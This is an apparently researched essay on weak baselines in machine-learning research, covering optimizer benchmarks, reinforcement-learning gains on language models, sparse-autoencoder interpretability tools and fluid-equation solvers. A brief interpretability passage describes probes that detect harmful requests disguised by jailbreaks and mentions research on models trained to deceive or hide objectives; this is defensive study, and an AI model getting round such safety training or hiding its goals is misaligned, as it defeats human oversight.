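Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, report the results of the first competition, which attracted 18 submissions from ten teams. Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, won the main division. It trained about 28% faster on average than the baseline, NAdamW, and about 2% faster than the runner-up. Five submissions beat the baseline. In the division without outside tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat it, by about 8%. A matrix-based method won here under very different rules from those of Wen and colleagues, with speed measured by running time rather than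 by the amount of data.

There are several objections to the competition, many of which the organizers raise themselves:

- The average speed-ups treat a failed run as if it had reached the target just after the time limit, which flatters unreliable methods. One submission succeeded on only four of eight tasks but came third by this measure. The official score penalizes failure more heavily.
- Competitors know the target errors and time limits beforehand. Someone with a new task doesn't know how long to train or what error is achievable.
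- The eight tasks do not include pretraining a language model to predict the next word, so the result says little about the optimizers' largest use.
- The test measures particular programs. Before the organizers improved their code, the same task could take up to 60% longer in one of the two permitted software frameworks than in the other. They reduced most such gaps to within 12%.
- Scoring took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, which few groups could afford to repeat.

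The winner does not seem to depend on a lucky choice of tasks. When Kasimbeg and colleagues removed one task at a time and recalculated the scores, the winning submissions changed in only one case. But a ranking based on five trials may differ from one based on a hundred. Dahl and colleagues found that momentum methods scored below AdamW largely because it is hard to design a good search space for them, a difficulty that would matter less with more trials.

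### What "properly tuned" can mean

No one can prove that a modern optimizer baseline is properly tuned, in the literal sense that no other setting would improve it. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers for language models, lists nine things to tune in a strong AdamW baseline, from the learning rate to numerical precision. Trying three options for each in every combination would take 19,683 training runs. Finding one better setting is enough to show that a baseline is not properly tuned, as Wen and colleagues did for the GPT-3 recipe.

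A researcher can support a more limited claim, such as that she gave AdamW 50 random trials within stated ranges and kept the setting with the lowest validation loss after 10 billion tokens. "Properly tuned" then means using the best setting that a stated search method found within a stated search space and budget, for a stated goal. The experiments above show that changing any of these can change the winner. A fair comparison should give both optimizers the same goal and a comparable budget, but each its own search space. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion, another newer optimizer, and about 0.1 for AdamW, so giving both the same value would handicap one of them.

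This definition still lets readers judge how well a baseline was tuned, because the researcher must describe what she did. If she reports that she fixed ε at 10⁻⁸ and tried three learning rates, readers can see that her claim of proper tuning is weak. They can also check whether the best setting lies well inside the search range, as Choi and colleagues did for their own searches. If it lies at the edge, there may be better settings outside the range. A curve of expected validation performance that is still improving at the last trial suggests that the budget was too small. And if an optimizer loses to one of its own special cases, as when Adam loses to momentum, the search missed settings that would at least have tied.

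## Reinforcement learning on language models: a starting model scored too low

When researchers train an existing language model further, the baseline is the model they started with. They only need to measure its score, but measuring it poorly produces a weak baseline, just as poor tuning does.

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many groups tried to improve language models through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes solutions to mathematics problems, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. The reported gain is the trained model's benchmark score minus the starting model's.

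The starting model's weights stay fixed, so it has no learning rate to tune. Its score depends instead on how the researcher runs the test:

- The prompt may or may not use the chat format the model expects, ask for the answer in a marked box, or begin with a few worked examples (few-shot prompting).
- The temperature controls how randomly the model picks each next token. At zero it always picks the most probable one.
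- The output limit cuts off long solutions, and a solution without a final answer scores zero.
- The answer extractor is the program that finds the final answer in the model's text. It may miss a correct answer in an unexpected place.

The starting model can score too low even when both models are evaluated with identical settings. A model that has only learned to continue text may give the right answer in a sentence when the extractor looks for a boxed answer, or it may keep writing until it reaches the length limit. RLVR never rewards an answer the extractor can't find, so the trained model learns to box its answer and finish within the limit.

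### Seven papers and their starting scores

In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that had attracted wide attention on social media. They compared the score each paper reported for its model before training with published scores for the same model, either from its developers or from the standardized tests that Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran for *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Most of the papers reported a starting score that was far too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model, so a better prompt or temperature would have raised the score more than the training did.

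One of the seven was *Spurious Rewards* by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025). It reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, improved greatly on the 500 problems of MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or favored wrong answers. According to Graphcore Research's summary, the model's starting score in the paper was 49.4%, whereas Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3%. The table recalculates the gains that Chandak and colleagues quote from the paper's first version.

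| What training rewarded | Reported gain | Implied final score | Gain over 64.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 78.2 | 13.9 |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 | 75.9 | 11.6 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 74.0 | 9.7 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 24.4 | 73.8 | 9.5 |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 | 70.8 | 6.5 |
| The right answer format | 16.4 | 65.8 | 1.5 |

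With correct rewards, about half of the gain is left. With random rewards, less than a third is left.

The last column assumes that a better test would not have raised the trained models' scores. If it had raised them by 15 points too, the reported gains would not change. Scoring both models under the same conditions would test this directly, but Chandak and colleagues knew of no public copies of the trained models. Scores for similar models suggest that the assumption is roughly right. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. These scored between 76.5 and 79.4, close to the 78.2 implied here for correct rewards and far from the 93 that another 15 points would give.

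The evidence on the other six papers is less complete, because Chandak and colleagues had to guess at the causes from the settings the papers disclosed. Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, lists several of these suspected faults. One paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example and reported a rise from 36.0 to 73.6 on MATH-500. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the starting model at 51.7, which would reduce the gain from 37.6 points to 21.9. Another paper rewarded a model for being confident, but its starting model didn't follow the expected answer format. With the usual boxed format, the starting model scored higher than the trained one. Two more papers ran their tests at temperatures of 0 or 0.1, which may have lowered the starting scores.

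Some of the developers' scores used few-shot prompts, while the trained models got no examples. Chandak and colleagues concede that this is not fully fair, but they argue that training that improves reasoning should at least beat few-shot prompting, which requires no training. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to use a method, but both models need the same choice of prompts if the goal is to measure what training changed.

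### Thirty problems and a random seed

Many RLVR papers report scores on AIME'24. It has only 30 competition problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 random seeds each. The seed affects which tokens a model samples, and changing only the seed moved a model's score by up to 15 points on AIME'24 and 13 on the 40-problem AMC'23.

The table below includes R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. It averaged 28.7 on AIME'24, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.8 × √2, or 6.8 points. If two groups each ran this model once, their scores would differ by 7 points or more about 30% of the time. If each group averaged ten runs, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to 2.1 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend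 at least ten seeds on such small benchmarks.

Changing the temperature changed scores by up to 15 points, even after averaging over seeds, and running the same model on another computing cluster changed them by up to 8. Hochlehnert and colleagues advise tuning the temperature separately for each model, much as the learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each optimizer.

### Which gains held up

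They then tested published models on six benchmarks, using the same software, several seeds, and settings suited to each model. The table shows some of the results as the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS3 (reinforcement learning) | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 |
| DeepScaleR (reinforcement learning) | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
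| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Developers' instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero (reinforcement learning) | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| Developers' instruction-tuned version | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker (trained on written solutions) | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

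In the re-test, most reinforcement learning on R1-Distill added little, and only DeepScaleR improved robustly. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but none was statistically significant when re-tested.

Reinforcement learning did help the Qwen models that had not yet been trained on R1's solutions. The gains were significant but usually smaller than those from the developers' own instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer questions and follow requests. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception. Oat-Zero also beat the instruction-tuned version on AIME'24, though not on MATH-500.

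Models that learned from larger models' written solutions improved most consistently. This comparison is uneven because the solutions pass on some of a stronger model's ability, while reinforcement learning uses only the starting model's own attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning overfits, because several gains on AIME'24 did not carry over to the newer AIME'25. Oat-Zero, for example, gained 7.3 points on AIME'24 and 0.1 on AIME'25. But AIME'25 is also a small set, and it was harder for these models, so a missing gain there is only modest evidence of overfitting.

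Even a standardized test can score a starting model too low. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B got 3.3% on MATH-500 in this evaluation, compared with 57.5% for its instruction-tuned version. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) found that almost all of the base model's outputs ran to the length limit. That paper's test conditions were different, but the model may have scored 3.3% more because it failed to stop writing than because it couldn't solve the problems.

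### The reply from the Spurious Rewards team

Shao and colleagues responded in June 2025 with new experiments in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*. They agreed that prompts change starting scores, which makes absolute scores from different papers hard to compare, but reported that their findings held across several prompts. They also found that putting meaningless placeholder text before the question raised the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt. The placeholder text did better than every existing prompt they tried, including the one Hochlehnert and colleagues had used.

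If nonsense in the prompt adds 19.4 points without any training, a gain of 21.4 points from random rewards is little evidence of new reasoning ability. But Shao and colleagues had argued that training can bring out abilities a model already has, not that random rewards teach it to reason, so the result supports their view as well as the critics'. They also warned against drawing broad conclusions from Qwen models, since the effect often failed to appear in other model families. The two sides mainly disagree about whether ordinary test settings would have brought out the same abilities.

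The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* still reports gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 points from correct ones. It attributes the first gain to clipping, the training algorithm's limit on each update. Clipping can strengthen habits the model already has, even when the rewards contain no information. One such habit may be solving problems with code, because adding "Let's solve this using Python" to the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 15.0 points.

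### Separating format from reasoning

Training may instead have produced a real improvement in the score by teaching the model the answer format. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues gained 13.8 points by rewarding format alone, nearly half of the 29.1 they gained by rewarding correct answers. Random rewards produced a larger gain than the format reward, so format is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Users may well value a model that puts its answers in the right place, but a better answer extractor or prompt could provide much of the same benefit without training.

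Lyu separated the two effects by scoring the same stored outputs twice, first with extractors from public code, many of which look for a box, and then with an extractor that accepts an answer either in the box or in the text. The format gain is the gain under the first extractor minus the gain under the second. On 500 school science questions, one trained model beat its starting model by 30.6 points under a box-only extractor and by 9.8 under the more flexible one. The format gain was therefore 20.8 points, or 68% of the reported gain.

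Across four pairs of models with 7 billion weights and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain from reinforcement learning fell from 22.5 points to 4.0 when a flexible extractor was used to find the answers. Lyu attributes 82% of the gain to format. This share was 77% when language models read the responses instead. It was still 79% when the prompt asked for a boxed answer, because the starting models followed this instruction less often than the trained ones.

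These percentages don't apply to RLVR in general. In one pair of models with 32 billion weights each, almost none of the gain came from format. On MATH-500 and a test of grade-school problems, both the starting and the trained models boxed nearly every answer that the flexible extractor could read, so the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. Lyu also chose the prompts and used some extractors on benchmarks where the extractors' developers don't use them, so the 82% is not an estimate of the error in published scores.

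Re-scoring can find an answer in an unexpected place, but it can't recover an answer that the model never gave because it hit the output limit or had a poor prompt. A fuller experiment would compare the trained model with the starting model under its best prompt and with a copy of the starting model trained only on format. The researcher would choose each model's prompt and temperature on validation problems, then test all three on new problems with a generous output limit, many seeds and a flexible answer extractor. If the trained model still scored higher than both others, format and poor test settings would be unlikely to explain the gain.

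### Tuned prompts against default prompts

Tuning the starting model's prompt can overcorrect for a low score. If a researcher tries 50 prompts on the benchmark and reports the best result, best-of-N inflation makes the starting model look too strong, and a useful training method may appear worthless. The placeholder prompt carries some of this risk, but with 500 problems and a gain of 19.4 points, luck can explain only a small part of that gain.

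Xu and colleagues address this problem in comparisons between a tuned prompt and the default one. After tuning, they freeze a shortlist of prompts and take a fresh pool of questions, which they split in two many times. In each split, they use one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to measure the weighted score. They average the results over the splits and estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions. In tests with eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, this method sometimes changed the conclusion about whether the tuned prompt beat the default.

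The weighting rule also affects that conclusion. In the main experiments, each prompt's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, which lies between 0 and 1, so a prompt that scores 0.70 gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 0.60. The result is close to a plain average over the shortlist, so it will usually be lower than the score of the prompt a user would choose. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate need not match the performance of the prompt that tuning returns. A simpler way to find out whether tuning helps is to choose one prompt using validation questions and compare it with the default on new ones.

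### Has practice changed?

Some groups now average many runs, and their scores have held up fairly well. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 published scores of trained models with new scores averaged over 32 runs. DAPO-Qwen-32B and AceReason-Nemotron-14B, whose developers had averaged 32 or 64 runs, came within 1.6 points of their published scores. Polaris-7B fell from 72.6 to 66.5 on AIME'24 even though its developers had also averaged 32 runs, so averaging doesn't remove differences in prompts and other settings. Open-RS3 had the largest drop, from 46.7 to 30.9. Six of the 14 published scores were lower than the new ones, so the errors do not all favor the new method.

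Tu and colleagues want researchers to give both models the same number of attempts per problem, use at least three seeds, and check whether the model has already seen the benchmark. Given the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B produced the right answer 58% of the time, which suggests that it had memorized some of the problems. It got none right on AIME'25, but this contrast is weaker evidence of memorization than it seems, because the model solves only about 9% of those problems even when it sees them in full.

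Released models and outputs have made checks like Lyu's possible, but the measured gain can still depend on which answer extractor is used. Lyu's October 2026 study took its extractors from widely used public code. For the same pair of models, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains measured with these extractors differed by a median of 15 points.

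## Interpretability and steering: complex tools against prompts and linear probes

A new prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score almost as much as training on random rewards did. Prompts are also a strong baseline for interpretability tools, which researchers build to see what a language model is computing and sometimes to change it. These tools work on the model's activations. At each layer, the activation for each token is a vector x of a few thousand numbers, which carries information about the text so far.

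A linear probe is a simple classifier. It learns a weight vector w from labelled examples and predicts that a concept is present if w · x + b is high enough.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite x as a few active features from a very long list:

z = σ(x · W_enc + b_enc), then x̂ = z · W_dec + b_dec

The vector z has one entry per feature, perhaps 131,000, and σ sets most of them to zero. Training brings the reconstruction x̂ close to x while penalizing the number of active features. Researchers hope each feature will then represent one concept. To identify the concept, they usually have a language model read texts on which the feature is active and write a short label.

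Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector v to its activations x as it generates text: x ← x + α · v. The vector can be an SAE feature's row of W_dec or, in the difference-in-means method, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. If these averages were (0.9, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.2), v would be (0.8, 0). The strength α is a hyperparameter. If it is too low, nothing changes, and if it is too high, the text becomes nonsense.

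Safety researchers wanted these tools because a model's answers may not reveal its goals. Some hoped to use SAEs to list everything a model represents and then check the list for signs of deception. As a way to control models, steering might be harder to get around than prompts and fine-tuning, and easier to understand. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so for years researchers judged SAEs by indirect measures such as reconstruction error. In 2025, several groups instead compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks.

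### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested these tools on two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs from Google DeepMind. A language model then wrote example texts for each concept, including 144 for training.

The first task was to detect whether a text contains the concept. Some test texts used a related word in a different sense. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a method scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

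The second task was to steer the model so that it worked the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on use of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and any rating of 0 makes the overall score 0. For each steering method and concept, Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths on five instructions and scored it on five others.

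For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt telling Gemma to include the concept. The fine-tuning baselines included LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model's weights, and LoReFT, which trains a small edit to its activations. ReFT-r1 was Wu and colleagues' new method. The table shows averages over both models and all four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
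|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

Prompting steered more than five times as well as the SAEs. Its steering score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the SAEs' score stayed about the same. Difference-in-means had a much smaller lead over the SAEs, winning 59% of the concept-by-concept comparisons. The linear probe was excellent at detecting concepts but steered worse than the SAEs.

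The detection scores suggest that the labels were a large part of the SAEs' problem. The other methods learned from texts written to fit the label, so a wrong label didn't lower their scores, but an SAE feature responds to whatever it learned in its own training. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to pick a feature, the SAEs' score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' weak results. But 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words, and choosing features this way didn't improve steering.

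### Detection on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, studied detection more thoroughly, using 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. One asks whether a headline made the front page, another whether a sentence is grammatical. They expected SAE features to help most where an ordinary probe struggles to learn, so they made the task harder in four ways:

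- They cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- On eight datasets, they changed the test texts, for example by translating them into another language.

The SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes. The baselines, which started from the raw activations, were logistic regression, logistic regression on compressed activations, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, with ten settings tried for each.

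Kantamneni and colleagues measured what SAEs add to a practitioner's toolkit by picking the method with the best validation score for each dataset, first without SAE probes among the candidates and then with them. With plenty of data, an SAE probe came out best on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the test score because a worse method sometimes gets the best validation score by chance. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful gain when data was scarce or unbalanced.

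The validation data were misleading when labels were wrong or the test texts had changed, so in those cases the paper compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe did no better than logistic regression with wrong labels and often did worse on changed texts. One feature that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French.

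In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising SAE results kept disappearing when they built better baselines, even though they "really wanted SAEs to win". On some noisy datasets, SAEs seemed to win only because the researchers had taken the best of several test scores.

The clearest case involved using more than one token. Kantamneni and colleagues had first used only the activations at the last token, and the SAE probes won on just 2.2% of datasets. Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a small advantage for SAEs on a single dataset, using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6%, but the baselines still used only the last token. Taking the highest values for the baselines too would not have been a fair comparison, because a high value is meaningful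 for an SAE feature but means little for one raw number in an activation vector. So they built a baseline probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and including it lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%.

### DeepMind changes its priorities

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published further negative results in 2025. Two of them had also worked on the 113-dataset study, so the two projects are not fully independent. The team trained probes to detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and then tested the probes on new datasets with different jailbreaks.

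Linear probes were nearly perfect even on the new data. A single SAE feature could not fit the training set. About 20 features could fit it and did well on similar prompts, but they did clearly worse on the new data. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of x also did worse on the new data, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information.

The team suspected that its SAEs were at a disadvantage because they had been trained on general text instead of conversations with the model. Further training on conversations closed about half the gap to the linear probes. The SAEs were still at a disadvantage because the probes benefited from what the SAEs had found. The SAEs had revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and the team removed these differences, which kept the probes from learning them.

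DeepMind's team made basic SAE research a lower priority and turned to other topics, such as comparing related models and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. The team still uses SAEs to look for flaws in datasets and did not call them useless. Smith and colleagues say that their probing results alone would not have justified the change, but that other groups had found similar problems and there were few convincing successes.

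Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the experiment shows. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on new data. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, which is a question about interpretability in general. A member of the team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggests the SAEs failed to find the right concepts.

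### Choosing features by their effect

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench steered with the wrong features. A feature that is active when a concept appears in the input does not necessarily make the model write about that concept. When they amplified a feature that responds to the word "primary", the model eventually repeated only "school". Amplifying a feature that promotes the word "hair" produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

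They propose an output score to identify the second kind of feature. First, they multiply the feature's row of W_dec by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token, which gives the 20 tokens the feature promotes most directly. Then they strongly amplify the feature after the neutral words "In my experience," and calculate

(1 − r / |V|) · p,

where p is the new probability of the highest-ranked of these tokens, r is its rank among all tokens, and |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in this value. It requires no labelled examples.

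The table compares their scores on Gemma-2-9B with those copied from AxBench.

| Steering score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, from AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun with all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but rerunning the experiment raised the scores before they selected any features. At layer 31, the rerun accounts for three quarters of the improvement. Selecting features multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

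They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could explain the higher scores in the rerun. The order of averaging may also matter. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes AxBench as taking the harmonic mean of the ratings for each text and then averaging over texts. Arad and colleagues average each of the three ratings over five texts before taking the harmonic mean, which can raise the score but never lower it. Suppose one fluent text expresses the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but omits the concept. Each scores 0 in AxBench, but averaging first gives ratings of 1, 1 and 2, and an overall score of 1.2.

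Arad and colleagues copied the LoRA and prompting scores, so those methods did not get this benefit. The copied scores also cover all 500 concepts, while the selected SAE scores leave out every concept whose feature failed the test. Someone who needs one of those concepts would need another feature or method. The experiment therefore shows that selection helps SAEs, but not that SAEs have nearly caught up with LoRA.

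### A critical re-test can be mistuned too

When researchers try to show that a popular method performs poorly, bad settings for that method make their case look stronger, as nearly happened when Shehzad and colleagues tested the recommender DGCF. AxBench also used SAEs as a baseline for its own method, ReFT-r1. ReFT-r1 was trained on examples of each concept, while the SAE feature was chosen by its automatic label. The experiment shows that SAEs used in this way steer badly, but not how well they would steer with better features.

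The 113-dataset study has a smaller problem of this kind, because Kantamneni and colleagues ran every probe on layer 20, chosen because the baselines did best there. A commenter on their post objected that the model might represent some concepts clearly only at another layer. An ordinary probe can make up for this by combining many weak clues at layer 20, which an SAE probe limited to a few features can't do. The reply was that this was a "fair point" but unlikely to make a big difference. On the other hand, Kantamneni and colleagues favored the SAEs by using average test scores to decide which ones to include.

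Kantamneni and Engels had hoped for a positive result, and DeepMind's team had built Gemma Scope and gave its SAEs extra training after the first disappointing scores. Both teams are less likely to have neglected the SAEs than a team that used them only as a baseline, so their negative results on detection are more convincing than AxBench's on steering.

### Known and unknown concepts

Another reply is that these benchmarks test SAEs on the wrong task. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) points out that in detection and steering, the researcher names the concept beforehand. A linear probe needs examples of that concept, so it can't look for something nobody has thought of. An SAE doesn't need such examples, so an auditor might use one to discover what biases a model's decisions, or a medical researcher to find an unexpected predictor of disease. Poor scores on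 known concepts would then be weak evidence about how well SAEs serve their main use.

This is a good reason not to dismiss SAEs, but discoveries made with them should also be compared with baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE to find that, in a dataset for telling AI-written from human text, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. They first thought that only an SAE could have shown this, but when they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation. Marks gives two examples from his own work. In an exercise where researchers looked for a model's hidden objective, searching its training data by meaning was a good baseline. In another task, he and his colleagues had used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender, but deleting gendered words also worked well.

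SAEs still had some advantages in these comparisons. Kantamneni and Engels found the flaws in their datasets much more easily with SAEs, partly because of existing software. They also doubt that their ordinary probe would reveal a pattern that was only the second or third most important. They suggest a benchmark that gives people a short time to investigate a model, where the convenience of SAEs would count as a benefit.

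The evidence from a grammar dataset is more ambiguous. A single SAE feature did much better than logistic regression on sentences that were probably mislabelled. But the two were about equally accurate across all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse on the correctly labelled ones.

### The evidence from 2026

Because the true features in real activations are unknown, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial data with features they had chosen. The SAEs recovered only 9% of them. This matters for discovery because a tool that misses most features can't assure us that a model has no concerning ones. The features it does find may still be useful, and real activations may differ from the artificial data.

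Jørgensen and Hansen call their study a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They labelled SAE features with the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best feature-tag matches for each site. On several sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Prompting was still better, though they consider it a somewhat unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow instructions. This unfairness matters when judging how well SAEs capture concepts, but not when choosing a method to make a model talk about a topic such as baseball.

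They too copied the LoRA score, which was measured on different concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than in AxBench, possibly because the tags are simpler than the old labels, so LoRA might have scored higher as well. The 50 best matches are concepts that the SAE is known to represent, whereas AxBench sampled from the whole list. Jørgensen and Hansen say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept, so a shared strength can't explain the improvement.

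Better feature selection does seem to help, although researchers disagree about which method is best. Jørgensen and Hansen got only a modest gain from the output score that Arad and colleagues proposed. Even without that score, features chosen by their match to the tags steered better than random ones. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best strategy. An SAE may split one concept among several features, and features that point in nearly the same direction as a linear probe tend to steer about equally well. The paper therefore suggests including these related features too.

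As of October 2026, prompting remains the better way to steer a model towards a known concept, and a linear probe is the better default for detecting one. SAEs steer better than AxBench suggested, but it is unclear how close they come to fine-tuning, because neither rebuttal retrained LoRA on its own concepts and scored it with the same judge. For unknown concepts, a fair test would give one group an SAE and another the best other tools, with the same model and the same number of hours, and count the real problems each group finds.

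## Counting weak baselines across a literature, and building strong ones automatically

Rerunning other people's methods takes a lot of work and requires their code and data, so most re-tests, like those of the neural recommenders, cover only a few papers. Such studies show that weak baselines exist, but estimating how common they are requires checking a large part of a field's papers against the same rules.

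### A count by hand: machine learning for fluid equations

Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the speed of a fluid vary across space and time. A standard numerical solver divides space into cells and time into steps, then calculates an approximate solution. Smaller cells make the solution more accurate but slower to compute. Machine-learning solvers usually learn from solutions produced by a standard solver, and their main promised advantage is speed.

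McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed the papers that compare the two kinds of solver on fluid-related equations. They judged each comparison by two rules:

- It must compare the solvers at equal accuracy or at equal running time.
- The standard solver must use an efficient method for the equation in question.

Suppose a standard solver takes 100 seconds on a fine grid, with an error of 0.1%, and 1 second on a coarse grid, with an error of 3%. A neural network takes 2 seconds and also has an error of 3%. A paper that compares the network with the solver on the fine grid will report a 50-fold speed-up. But switching the solver to the coarse grid gives a 100-fold speed-up, so the solver is twice as fast as the network at the same error.

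The second rule is harder to follow because even specialists struggle to predict which numerical method will be best for an equation, and the best can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one.

McGreivy and Hakim searched the publication lists of 258 researchers and the papers citing two key articles. They found 358 candidate papers, and 82 met their criteria. In 76 of these, the authors claimed to outperform a standard method. By the two rules, 60 of the 76 (79%) had a weak baseline, 14 had a fair one, and 2 were doubtful. In 25 of those 60, the standard method was inefficient. The other 35 broke only the rule about equal accuracy or time. That rule takes much less expertise to follow, since the researcher only has to run the same solver on a coarser grid.

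The verdicts depend on which methods the two reviewers judged efficient, but the reviewers passed a paper when they were unsure. They also reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. The table shows six of these reruns.

| Equation | Published claim for machine learning | Against a stronger baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Fluid flow in two dimensions | 80 times faster | Slightly slower |
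| Transport by a current, one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, a simplified model of flow | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, often used to find pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The standard solver won in seven of the ten cases. This is not an estimate for the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems. They also strengthened only the baselines, as Rendle and colleagues had done with recommenders.

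A count of published comparisons misses the ones that researchers never reported. To estimate this effect, McGreivy and Hakim examined a second group of 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, solvers that researchers know are slower than standard methods on such problems. Of these papers, 8% mentioned relative speed or compute use in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed to beat their baselines.

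### Later work on the same solvers

Brandstetter (2024) responded to McGreivy and Hakim's review with *Envisioning better benchmarks for machine learning PDE solvers*, published in the same journal. He had co-written one of the ten papers they reran. He accepted that their analysis had revealed problems with fair comparison and called for stronger benchmark problems.

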